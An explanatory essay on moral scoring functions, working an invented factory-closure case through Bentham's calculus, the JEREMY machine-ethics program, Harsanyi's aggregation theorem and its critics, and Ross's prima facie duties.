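# Scoring moral choices: how to weigh outcomes that mix good and bad effects

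## What a moral scoring function is

A moral scoring function is a rule that gives each option one number, so that the option with the highest number is the one to choose. Most such rules add up an option's effects, counting good effects as positive and bad effects as negative, and weighting each by how much it matters. Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist and philosopher who gave utilitarianism its systematic form, published a procedure of this kind in 1789, and computer scientists have since turned it into software. Philosophers disagree about whether a number can settle a moral question, and much of this disagreement depends on details of the arithmetic that are easy to miss without working through a case.

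In an invented example, the factory case, a town council has to decide whether to close a factory. Closing it would prevent 2 early deaths and spare 5,000 people mild headaches. It would also put 200 people out of work and break the council's written promise to keep the factory open.

| | Keep it open | Close it |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 2 | 0 |
| People with mild headaches | 5,000 | 0 |
| People who lose their jobs | 0 | 200 |
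| Written promise | kept | broken |

Neither column is better on every row, so the council has to weigh the rows against each other. A scoring function is one way to do that openly.

The *options* are the two columns. The *criteria* are the respects in which the council judges the options, here the four rows. An option's *level* on a criterion is how it does in that respect: 5,000 headaches, say, or none. A *scale* turns levels into numbers, which takes no thought for deaths and rather a lot for a promise. A *weight* is the exchange rate between a unit on one criterion's scale and a unit on another's. *Probabilities* come in when nobody is sure what will happen. Last, a *combining rule* makes one number out of all this. The usual choice is the *additive rule*, which multiplies each level by its weight and sums the results:

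S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, vᵢ(a) is its numerical level on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. There are other combining rules, such as ranking options by their single worst effect, but when people speak of weighing goods against harms, they nearly always mean this one.

Suppose one job loss counts as 1, one headache as 0.01 and one early death as 100. These figures are arbitrary, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Keeping the factory open scores −(2 × 100 + 5,000 × 0.01), or −250. Closing it scores −200, minus whatever the broken promise counts for. So the council should close the factory if breaking the promise is less bad than 50 job losses, and keep it open if breaking the promise is worse. The formula doesn't determine how much the broken promise counts for, so someone on the council has to decide.

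When effects are uncertain, the standard move is to score every way things might turn out, multiply each score by its probability, and add:

EV(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(a, s)

Here s is a possible outcome, and p(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the council picks option a. Suppose the factory's fumes have only an even chance of causing the two deaths. The deaths then contribute −100 instead of −200, so keeping the factory open scores −150. Closing it scores lower than that, even if the promise is given no weight.

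### Kinds of scale

A moral score means little unless the effects it combines can be measured on a scale that allows arithmetic. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members argued for seven years without agreeing. One of them held that a law about the size of sensations was meaningless until someone said what adding them meant. People make nearly the same objection to adding up pleasures and pains.

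The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought the committee was really disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed classifying scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the facts they record. Three of his types of scale matter for moral scores.

An *ordinal* scale records only order, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. Renumbering doesn't change which item is the median, but it can change how means and weighted sums compare, so a ranking of harms alone doesn't justify adding them. Suppose the harms in the factory case, leaving aside the promise, are ranked as headache 1, job loss 2 and early death 3. Keeping the factory open then produces 5,006 units of harm and closing it produces 400, so closing it scores better. If the same ranking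 is renumbered 1, 100 and 1,000, keeping the factory open produces 7,000 units and closing it produces 20,000, so keeping it open scores better.

On an *interval* scale, differences are meaningful too, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is an example. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the second twice as warm as the first, but it does make sense to compare one rise in temperature with another. Changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the options, provided the weights are adjusted to match. If a criterion's numbers v are replaced by cv + d, with c positive, and its weight w is divided by c, its contribution changes from wv to wv + wd/c. The added term is the same for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Because the weight has to change with the unit, a weight of 10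 on "air quality" is meaningless unless the units of air quality are known.

A *ratio* scale has a real zero as well, and only the unit is free, as with length or weight. Stevens put counting first among the ratio scales. Four deaths are twice as many as two. (Whether they are twice as *bad* is a moral question, and the count does not answer it.)

Stevens tolerated some breaking of these rules. He noted that psychologists routinely took means of ordinal data, often with fruitful results, and that the means were wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. Some statisticians dislike the whole scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that software designers were using it to guide statistical packages while ignoring decades of criticism. That dispute is about which statistics suit which data, and it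 doesn't affect the flip in the factory case, which follows from algebra.

We can count headaches and jobs. Measuring how much they matter to somebody is harder, but there is a known way to put that on an interval scale too. The economist Binmore (2011) explains the method in *Jeremy Bentham*. The mathematician John von Neumann devised it in the 1940s. We choose one outcome better than anything under discussion and one worse, and assign them 100 and 0. We then offer the person a choice between the thing being valued and a lottery ticket that yields one of those two outcomes, and we raise the chance of the better outcome until she accepts the ticket. If she first accepts at 75%, the thing is worth 75 to her. If the end points had been 212 and 32, it would have been worth 167, just as 75 degrees Celsius is 167 degrees Fahrenheit.

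This gives each person a scale of her own but no way to compare it with anyone else's. Binmore likens such a comparison to judging which of two rooms is warmer without knowing whether their thermometers use the same degrees. Adding across people also requires deciding how one person's units convert into another's, and that conversion is as much a weight as any of the wᵢ.

### Bentham's procedure

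Bentham had no such theory but added across people anyway. He wrote that a community's interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". Chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, explains how to calculate that sum.

Bentham lists four circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or smaller for one person: its intensity, its duration, its certainty or uncertainty, and its "propinquity or remoteness", meaning how soon it comes. To judge an act that produces the pleasure or pain, he adds two more, which he says strictly belong to the act and not to the sensation. Fecundity is the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, as when one pain brings on others. Purity is the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not follow. When more than one person is considered, he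 adds a seventh circumstance, extent, which is the number of people the pleasure or pain reaches.

The summing then goes in this order:

1. Pick one of the people whom the act seems to affect most directly, and value each pleasure it seems to give her in the first instance.
2. Value each pain it seems to give her in the first instance.
3. Value each pleasure that comes afterwards.
4. Value each pain that comes afterwards.
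5. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the balance. That is the good or bad tendency of the act for her.
6. Do the same for everyone else concerned. Add up the good tendencies, add up the bad ones, and take the balance for the community.

For a worker at the factory, the first pains of closure might be shock and the lost wage, and later pains might be debt and a forced move. A better job after two years would be a later pleasure. Bentham's accountant would go through these effects for each of the 200 workers, then do the same for the people with headaches. The accountant wouldn't count the broken promise itself, only the feelings it causes, such as anxiety or distrust among residents who relied on it.

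Bentham said outright that nobody should be expected to do all this before every decision. He thought the process could still "be always kept in view", and that real deliberation is more exact the closer it comes to the full process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) therefore treats the calculus as a model of ideal calculation. It adds that the usual name, "felicific calculus", was not his.

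Bentham had no unit for intensity. Duration can be measured in hours and certainty as a probability, and he was content to discount for remoteness at the market rate of interest, but he conceded in 1822 that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression". Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, bases a reading of Bentham on that concession. On this reading, each act delivers doses of different pleasures and pains, measured in discounted expected time, and each person converts these doses into happiness by applying their own intensity weights.

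Warke's illustration has two friends choosing between photography exhibitions. The first offers 12 units of visual pleasure, 6 of friendship and 8 of pain at impiety. The second offers 6 of visual pleasure, 6 of friendship and no pain. If pain is subtracted from the pleasures without any weighting, the first exhibition scores 10 and the second 12. Ben, who minds impiety, has weights of 0.3 for visual pleasure, 1.2 for friendship and −0.5 for pain, so he gets 6.8 from the first exhibition and 9 from the second. Geri, who does not mind impiety, has weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so she gets 7.2 from the first and 6 from the second. Together they get 14 from the first and 15 from the second, so the second is the right joint choice.

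That last step works because Warke has scaled each friend's weights to sum to 1, which is how he interprets Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. This interpretation is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it. If we doubled all of Geri's weights, on the assumption that she feels things twice as strongly, the totals would become 21.2 and 21, and the first exhibition would win even though her own ranking of the two had not changed.

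Bentham seems to have known that adding up happiness was hard to justify. He called the additivity of happiness a "fictitious postulatum", as Binmore reports, and compared adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears. He was drawn to money as a substitute. In manuscript notes collected in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), he remarks that money divides into countable parts, while pleasure and pain do not. In the same notes he calls money an exact measure, and the only possible one, of pleasures it did not cause. But he also saw that an extra pound does less for a rich man than for a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that money cannot measure utility directly.

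### JEREMY

A person can get some way with Bentham's procedure while leaving the unit vague, but a programmer has to define it. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article in the magazine Philosophy Now, gives this as a reason to program moral theories, because the work forces people to look closely at the details of applying them.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that scores actions according to hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone counted equally. For each action and each person it affects, the user picks one of five descriptions of what that person will feel, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods. JEREMY converts the descriptions into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods ("very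 likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely") into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and presents the action with the highest total. Of Bentham's seven circumstances, JEREMY keeps certainty and extent mostly unchanged and combines intensity and duration into a single estimate of the amount of pleasure or displeasure.

To apply the function to the factory case, we rate both early death and the loss of a job as "very displeasurable", the worst rating available, and a mild headache as "somewhat displeasurable". We treat every effect as very likely.

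| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep open: deaths | 2 × −2 × 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Keep open: headaches | 5,000 × −1 × 0.8 | −4,000 |
| **Keep open: total** | | **−4,003.2** |
| **Close: job losses** | 200 × −2 × 0.8 | **−320** |

JEREMY recommends closing the factory, and many people would agree, but its reason is odd because the headaches alone decide the result. Removing the deaths barely changes the margin. If the deaths remain but the headaches are removed, keeping the factory open scores −3.2 and closing it scores −320, so JEREMY would recommend that the council keep it running and let two people die. The options tie at 396 headaches. Closing would still score better if the headaches were rated "not very likely", since they would still contribute −1,000.

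The five levels set the exchange rates between effects, even though nobody entered a weight and there is no box for one. One early death equals one lost job, and either equals two mild headaches. Stevens's warning about unequal steps applies here, because the step from a headache to a death is exactly as long as the step from nothing to a headache. For two deaths to count as much as 5,000 headaches, each death would have to score −2,500. To outweigh just the 200 lost jobs, each death would have to score below −200.

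Not all of this is the program's fault. Its designers wanted simple inputs and rough estimates, and its input screen, which takes people one at a time, was not made for a whole town. A user could ask for more levels, but whoever adds one has to give it a number. Choosing those numbers also sets the weights, such as how many headaches count as much as one death.

The position of the scale's zero also affects the result. If the five levels are relabeled 5 to 1, as they might be in a questionnaire, and each option lists only the people it harms, keeping the factory open scores 8,001.6 and closing it scores 160. The recommendation reverses because keeping the factory open harms more people, and each of them adds a positive amount to its score. If all 5,202 people are listed under both options, closing leads again by the original margin of 3,683.2. Shifting the zero of an interval scale is harmless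 only when every option has the same number of terms in its sum and, in JEREMY, the same likelihoods on those terms.

The promise has no entry. The user could list disappointed residents as further people who feel displeasure, but the score would then reflect their disappointment, and breaking a promise that nobody remembered would not affect it.

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of their program might follow the theory better than a person would, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They also think the theory is consistent and complete, and that it can be made practical. But they say most ethicists would still reject the theory as counterintuitive, because it can allow the violation of one person's rights for a larger total, as when killing one unimportant person saves five important ones. They later built a second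 program, MedEthEx, which handles several duties at once and doesn't use fixed linear weights.

### Four positions

People who find JEREMY's treatment of the factory case absurd disagree about what went wrong. Some think the method was sound but the numbers were bad. They would still put everything on one scale and add it up, but with honest figures for what a death or a broken promise does to people's lives. Others would keep lives, jobs and promises as separate values and state the weights between them openly, perhaps as "swing weights", which depend on how much the available options differ on each criterion. A more radical objection is that the headaches, however many there were, should never have been added to the deaths, so a sound method must limit what can be added together. Some philosophers also deny that there is any true exchange rate between, say, a promise and a number of headaches.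 If they are right, better figures would not help.

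## The case for one scale and one sum

Utilitarians would reject JEREMY's figures for the factory case but keep the method. In their view, only how well people's lives go ultimately matters, so a broken promise is bad only to the extent that it harms someone, such as by ruining plans or damaging trust. They count everyone's gains and losses equally, and the best option is the one with the largest total.

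The first two claims are appealing. If one option is better for some residents and worse for none, anyone who prefers the alternative has to explain what is good about it, since it is better for nobody. And few people think the mayor's headache matters more than the same headache in another resident. Summing is harder to justify. We could agree that only people's lives matter, and matter equally, and still judge a town by how its worst-off resident fares. Bentham told his readers to sum but gave no reason for it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took summing for granted while arguing for the rest.

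In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem meant to fill this gap. If we choose consistently under risk and never go against what is better for everyone, we must rank outcomes by a sum. The argument depends on a particular way of assigning numbers to outcomes.

### Utilities from choices under risk

Von Neumann's lottery method, which gave an outcome the value 75 when a person would just swap it for a 75% chance of the best prize, works only if her choices hang together. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which they do. A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the standard version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give, a person's ranking of prospects must satisfy four axioms:

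- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B never reverses or removes the advantage of the better one.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

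For a worker at the factory, the best outcome is a better-paid job elsewhere, which we set at 1, and the worst is long unemployment, which we set at 0. She values a part-time job exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the better job and a 40% chance of unemployment, so the part-time job has a utility of 0.6. She values early retirement as much as the same gamble with only a 30% chance of the better job, so its utility is 0.3.

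Now suppose she faces an even chance of part-time work or early retirement. Independence lets us replace each outcome with the ticket she thinks is just as good. She then has a 45% chance of the better job, which is half of 60% plus half of 30%. The gamble's utility is therefore 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3. So the axioms imply the rule "multiply each utility by its probability and add", which the first formula for uncertain effects simply adopted.

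The scale can extend past its end points. If the smallest chance of a fortune for which the worker would give up the better job is 80%, the fortune has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the smallest chance she would accept is one in a thousand, the fortune has a utility of 1,000.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences. The philosopher John Broome restated the argument in terms of what is good for people, and most philosophers now follow him. The population is fixed, so questions about creating new people don't arise. There are three premises:

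1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the four axioms.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the four axioms too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the third premise *ex ante Pareto*. "Ex ante" means that we judge prospects before we know how things will turn out. The conclusion is that the overall utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the utilities of the people in it:

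W = Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, obtained by the lottery method, and aᵢ is a positive weight. The better of two prospects is the one with the higher expected W.

The proof is short for two people. We measure Ann's and Ben's utility each on a scale from 0 to 1, and set overall utility at 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Let a₁ be the overall utility when Ann is at her best and Ben at his worst, and a₂ the overall utility when Ben is at his best and Ann at her worst. We want the overall utility of an outcome in which Ann has 0.6 and Ben has 0.3.

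1. Keep Ben at his worst. For Ann, having 0.6 is as good as a 60% chance of her best outcome, and for Ben nothing changes. By the third premise the two are equally good overall, so Ann at 0.6 with Ben at 0 is worth 0.6a₁.
2. By the same reasoning, Ben at 0.3 with Ann at 0 is worth 0.3a₂.
3. Toss a coin. On heads, Ann gets 0.6 and Ben gets 0.3. On tails, both get 0.
4. Toss a different coin. On heads, Ann gets 0.6 and Ben gets 0. On tails, Ann gets 0 and Ben gets 0.3.
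5. Ann has the same chances under both coins, and so does Ben. By the third premise the coins are equally good overall. The first is worth half of what we are looking for, and the second is worth half of 0.6a₁ + 0.3a₂.

So the outcome is worth 0.6a₁ + 0.3a₂. This argument follows a proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. They attribute the addition to the laws of probability, which the axioms in the second premise introduce.

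The third premise makes overall goodness depend only on people's prospects. Without it, overall goodness could satisfy the axioms and still depend on the honour of the town or the sanctity of its promises. Harsanyi meant to exclude these, leaving no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". In the factory case, the premise implies that if breaking the promise leaves every resident's prospects unchanged, breaking it makes no difference to overall goodness. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves will therefore reject the premise, and the theorem gives no reason to accept it.

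The strength of this premise also determines what the weights can be. Pivato distinguishes three cases in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If we assume only that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall, we get a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so a council could count Ben's misfortunes as good. If prospects at least as good for everyone must be at least as good overall, no weight can be negative. The full premise makes every weight positive. The weights are unique, up to multiplying them all by the same number, only if each person also has something at stake that affects nobody else.

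People who value equality tend to object to step 5. The first coin leaves Ann and Ben both well off or both badly off, while the second always leaves one well off and the other badly off. If inequality is bad in itself, the first coin is better even though neither Ann nor Ben has reason to prefer it. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that this is a principled ground for rejecting the third premise.

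Completeness is also an assumption, and some philosophers deny it. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, discusses Broome's point that anyone who can rank every pair of prospects can rank pairs where one prospect is better for Ann and the other is better for Ben. Completeness therefore already requires some way of weighing Ann's gains against Ben's, and Harsanyi's theorem adds that it must be a weighted sum.

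### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Utilitarians add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which are numbers derived from how lotteries are ranked. The economist Amartya Sen objected for years that nobody had shown the two to be the same. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. She is then better off with 5 units of well-being for certain than with an even chance of 10 or nothing, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √10 is about 1.58. If two such people could have either 5 units each or 10 and 0, the total is 10 both ways, so a utilitarian must be indifferent. But Harsanyi's sum is about 4.47 for the equal division and 3.16 for the other. His premises would then support *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it.

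The economist John Weymark went further, concluding that we should attach no significance to the adding because the choice of numbers that add up is arbitrary. The four axioms concern only how prospects rank. We can replace a person's utilities with their cubes and still describe the same ranking, provided we also change the formula for combining them with probabilities. Overall goodness is then no longer a plain sum of the new numbers.

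However Sen's objection is answered, the theorem still implies that if a person should be cautious in gambling with her own well-being, we should be equally averse to inequality between people. A council that is cautious about risks to a person's well-being but indifferent to inequality between people violates one of the theorem's premises.

Broome answers Sen with what he calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. Utility and well-being then differ only in their zero and unit, like Fahrenheit and Celsius, so with suitable weights, adding up people's utility is equivalent to adding up their well-being. Broome grants that the hypothesis looks false at first, because it implies that a coin toss that would either double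 your well-being or take it all away is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. But he doubts that we have a clear enough idea of *how much* better one life is than another to know that the hypothesis is false. If we don't, we are free to use it as a definition.

Greaves develops this point to argue that the whole dispute between Harsanyi and his critics is "a semantic storm in a teacup". She compares it to movers describing the size of cubic packages. They can tell which package is bigger by seeing which doorways it fits through, but when one of them calls a package "twice as big", he could mean its width, its face area or its volume, and his past use of the words doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks "well-being" was like this before the 1940s. Everyone could say which life was better, but the word didn't pick out one scale for the differences. Harsanyi chose one, much as physics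 textbooks choose one of two quantities to call "mass" once relativity has shown that they differ. She adds that he chose sensibly, because the lottery scale comes from judgments of how much a change matters to a life, while a scale based on, say, the firing rate of neurons might have nothing to do with that.

If she is right, Harsanyi didn't make a mistake, but he didn't refute the prioritarian either. Someone who prefers another scale can describe the same ranking of outcomes using that scale and call it prioritarian. Health economists, for example, have valued poor health by asking how many years of it are as good as one year in good health. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method assumes a life's value is the sum of the values of its years, which rules out diminishing returns to living longer. They find a similar extra assumption in most of the alternatives. But anyone who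 accepts that assumption has a definite scale, and can then ask the substantive question of whether lottery utilities match it.

Weymark concedes, in the abstract of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), that Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked. He still denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to treat the lottery numbers as measures of how much people gain. He also argues that another of Broome's proposals brings in strength of preference as an extra ingredient.

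In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) respond to Sen's complaint by starting with a utilitarian who already has an independent measure of everyone's well-being and ranks outcomes by its sum, without considering risk. They then suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's second and third premises. The extended ranking orders outcomes by the sum of well-being and also, by Harsanyi's theorem, by a weighted sum of lottery utilities. Under mild technical conditions, two sums can rank all outcomes the same way only if their corresponding terms are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. So the original measure of well-being is itself a lottery utility, and anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must use some weighted sum of that same measure.

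This answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. It doesn't show that utilitarianism is true, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim that it does. A prioritarian could use the same proof. If she ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of well-being, and her ranking extends to lotteries, the square roots turn out to be the lottery utilities. She and the utilitarian can't both be right about the same people, and they disagree about whether it is good for a person to gamble with her well-being at even odds. Greaves, who had seen an unpublished version of the paper, objects to its starting point, because if "well-being" has no definite scale, the old-fashioned utilitarian's measure is a symbol with no agreed meaning.

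### Where the weights come from

Suppose all of this goes Harsanyi's way. The theorem still doesn't determine the weights, because a lottery scale has no natural unit. In this example Ann prefers Y and Ben prefers X, each by one unit:

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ann's numbers × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

X and Y tie with the first set of numbers. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten, Y scores higher. But she would make the same choice between any two lotteries under both sets, so we couldn't tell from her choices which set to use.

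We can undo the change by dividing Ann's weight by ten, but we first need to know her original weight. Harsanyi takes the overall ranking as given and derives the weights from it. On the first set of numbers, Ann and Ben have equal weights if the council ranks X and Y as equally good, but Ann has the larger weight if it ranks Y higher. Either ranking satisfies all three of Harsanyi's premises. Greaves therefore agrees with the critics that Harsanyi established at most *weighted* utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

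Mongin argues that rescaling everyone's utilities to make the weights equal is legitimate only if the overall ranking is supposed to stay the same when we rescale each person's numbers separately. He proves that this requirement leads to dictatorship. Suppose a rule turns people's utilities into an overall ranking that satisfies the four axioms, follows unanimous preference, and compares two options using only people's utilities for those two. If separate rescaling must never change the ranking, then one person's strict preferences always prevail. The table shows why: as long as Ann and Ben both have some weight and disagree, multiplying one person's numbers by enough will change the result. To avoid a dictator, the rule has to include some comparison between people.

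The assumption that gives equal weights is *impartiality*: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. So Ann at level 5 and Ben at level 8 is as good as Ann at 8 and Ben at 5. Write the sum with the weights already included in each person's utilities:

u_Ann(5) + u_Ben(8) = u_Ann(8) + u_Ben(5)

Rearranging this shows that the step from 5 to 8 adds as much to the sum for Ben as for Ann. The same is true of every pair of levels, so Ann and Ben have the same utility function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any comparison. This is a precise statement of Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one.

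The drawback is that "Ann at level 5" and "Ben at level 5" must mean the same level, which lottery choices can't establish. Harsanyi suggested imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being Ann or Ben, and who would take on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. If she is rational, she ranks outcomes by the average of the two utilities. But she must first decide how Ann's best and worst outcomes, as Ann feels them, compare with Ben's. Harsanyi conceded that the facts might not settle this. He argued that we must choose anyway, and that our choices will be *as if* we had compared, just as a rational gambler acts as if she had assigned probabilities to horses she knows little about. His argument fairly describes the council's position, since it can't close the factory or keep it open without favouring somebody, but it doesn't show which comparisons are correct.

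### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's second premise. Suppose the council has one job to give away, and Ann and Ben need it equally. It can give the job to Ann, or it can toss a coin. If having the job is worth 1 to either of them and going without is worth 0, the total is 1 whether the council picks Ann or tosses the coin, so the two options tie. Diamond thought the coin was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

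He was arguing against independence. Suppose a plan gives Ann the job whether the coin lands heads or tails, and we change it so that Ben gets the job on tails. Giving the job to Ben is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, and under the axioms, swapping one outcome for an equally good one can't improve a prospect. Anyone who prefers the coin toss therefore has to reject independence for overall goodness, even if she keeps it for her private choices. Without independence for overall goodness, the proof of Harsanyi's theorem fails, because step 1 relies on the same kind of swap.

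A utilitarian can reply that once the coin has landed, one person has a job and the other doesn't, just as if nobody had tossed it. Tossing a coin is useful because it prevents favouritism and resentment, and those effects already belong in the sum. Valuing fair chances for their own sake also seems odd. If the coin comes up heads, the council seems to have the same reason to toss it again as it had to toss it the first time, instead of giving Ann the job.

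The natural answer is that Ben has had his chance, but then the earlier toss changes what the outcome is like. Broome deals with the case this way, counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. "Ann gets the job after a fair toss" is then a better outcome than "Ann gets the job by decree", so tossing the coin has the higher sum without violating independence. This reply succeeds if unfairness really is bad for Ben, but it complicates the proof. The proof requires that outcomes and probabilities can be combined freely, and "Ann gets the job by decree" can't be a prize in a fair lottery. A defender could also abuse the reply by redescribing the outcomes whenever independence gives an unwelcome answer, which would make the axiom impossible to test.

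Harsanyi had another argument that doesn't use lotteries, so it avoids Diamond's objection. It builds on work by the economist Marcus Fleming and assumes *separability*, which means that when two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on anyone else's situation. We can use one small gain to Ann as a unit, divide Ben's holdings into steps that are each as good as that gain, do the same for a third person, and compare outcomes by counting steps. The argument needs at least three people and some technical conditions. Egalitarians will resist separability, because they may think it matters how Ann and Ben stand relative to the rest of the town. And because the argument doesn't involve lotteries, Broome can't use Bernoulli's hypothesis to show that equal steps are equal amounts of well-being.

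### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more out of any resource than anyone else would. Total utility is largest when the monster has everything and the rest of us have nothing. Counting everyone's gains impartially doesn't change this, because the monster's gains are bigger. Nozick supposes that the gains really are that large, so the problem doesn't come from the choice of units, as it did when we multiplied Ann's numbers by ten. Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would rule out the monster, but only by assuming that nobody can gain more than anybody else.

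If feeding the monster takes 50 units from each of 1,000 people, the monster must gain more than 50,000 for the total to rise. In a town ten times the size, it must gain more than 500,000. A monster that could outweigh any number of people therefore needs utilities with no upper limit. The lottery method allows them, since a person who would trade a good job for a one-in-a-million chance of some bliss gives that bliss a utility of a million. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require unlimited utilities. In the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin use, which covers a very wide range of lotteries, the axioms even imply that each person's utility has a limit. Adding impartiality makes the limit the same for everyone.

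One function with an upper limit, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention in another context, is u = 1 − e^(−w), where u is utility and w is well-being. However large w becomes, u never reaches 1. If the monster starts with a well-being of 1, its utility is about 0.63, and further bliss can add no more than 0.37. Lowering one ordinary person's well-being from 1 to 0 reduces total utility by 0.63, so the monster's gain can't justify even one such loss.

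But because the theorem ties inequality to risk, this function also determines which risks are worth taking for a single person. Someone with a well-being of 1 should refuse a gamble between unlimited bliss and a well-being of 0 unless the chance of bliss is above 63%. Some people will find that sensible and others absurdly timid. The view is also no longer utilitarian, unless we follow Broome and Greaves in letting u define well-being, in which case well-being itself has an upper limit. The function also has no lower limit, so raising one sufferer from a well-being of −10 to 0 adds about 22,000 to the sum, enough to outweigh taking more than 34,000 people from 1 to 0.

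## The case for several values with explicit weights

Harsanyi's third premise gives a broken promise no weight of its own. The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, thought we plainly don't believe this. Suppose keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, we should break the promise. Ross thought only a much larger gain could justify that.

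Utilitarians answer that the other consequences are never equal, because every broken promise damages the trust that makes promising useful. Ross replied that we can raise B's gain to cover the damage. If keeping the promise adds 50 units of trust, breaking it destroys 50, and B's gain is raised to 1,101, then keeping the promise produces 1,050 units in all and breaking it produces 1,051. One extra unit still doesn't seem enough to justify breaking it. Ross also imagined two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Whether the man keeps it will have no effect on anybody's trust in promises, but Ross thought he was still bound by it.

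The argument isn't decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* describes several counterexamples from his contemporary W. A. Pickard-Cambridge. In one, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin, and Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Most people would say Chuck no longer has to replace the string, which is easy to explain if promises matter because of the good they do. Ross had to say that both men assumed the promise would lapse in that case. Other defenders of maximising the good have preferred to count a broken promise as bad in itself and include it in the sum. They can then no longer claim that only people's lives matter, and they have to decide how bad a broken promise is compared with everything else.

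### Ross's duties

Ross listed seven kinds of duty, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and, as an implicit promise, telling the truth
- reparation for wrongs we have done
- gratitude for services others have done us
- justice, in the sense of matching happiness to merit
- beneficence, or making others better off
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

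Ross later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which left five. He called them *prima facie* duties. Each is a feature of an act that counts in its favour and would make it our duty if nothing counted against it. In his example, someone who has agreed to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and comes across an accident should stop and help. The appointment still counts, but helping is "more of a duty".

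Ross held that, overall, we ought to do the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He gave no way of working out this balance, though it sounds like an additive score, and said there were "no general rules" for comparing how stringent the duties are. He compared the overall judgment to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. On his view, we study the case and form an opinion, but can't be certain it is right.

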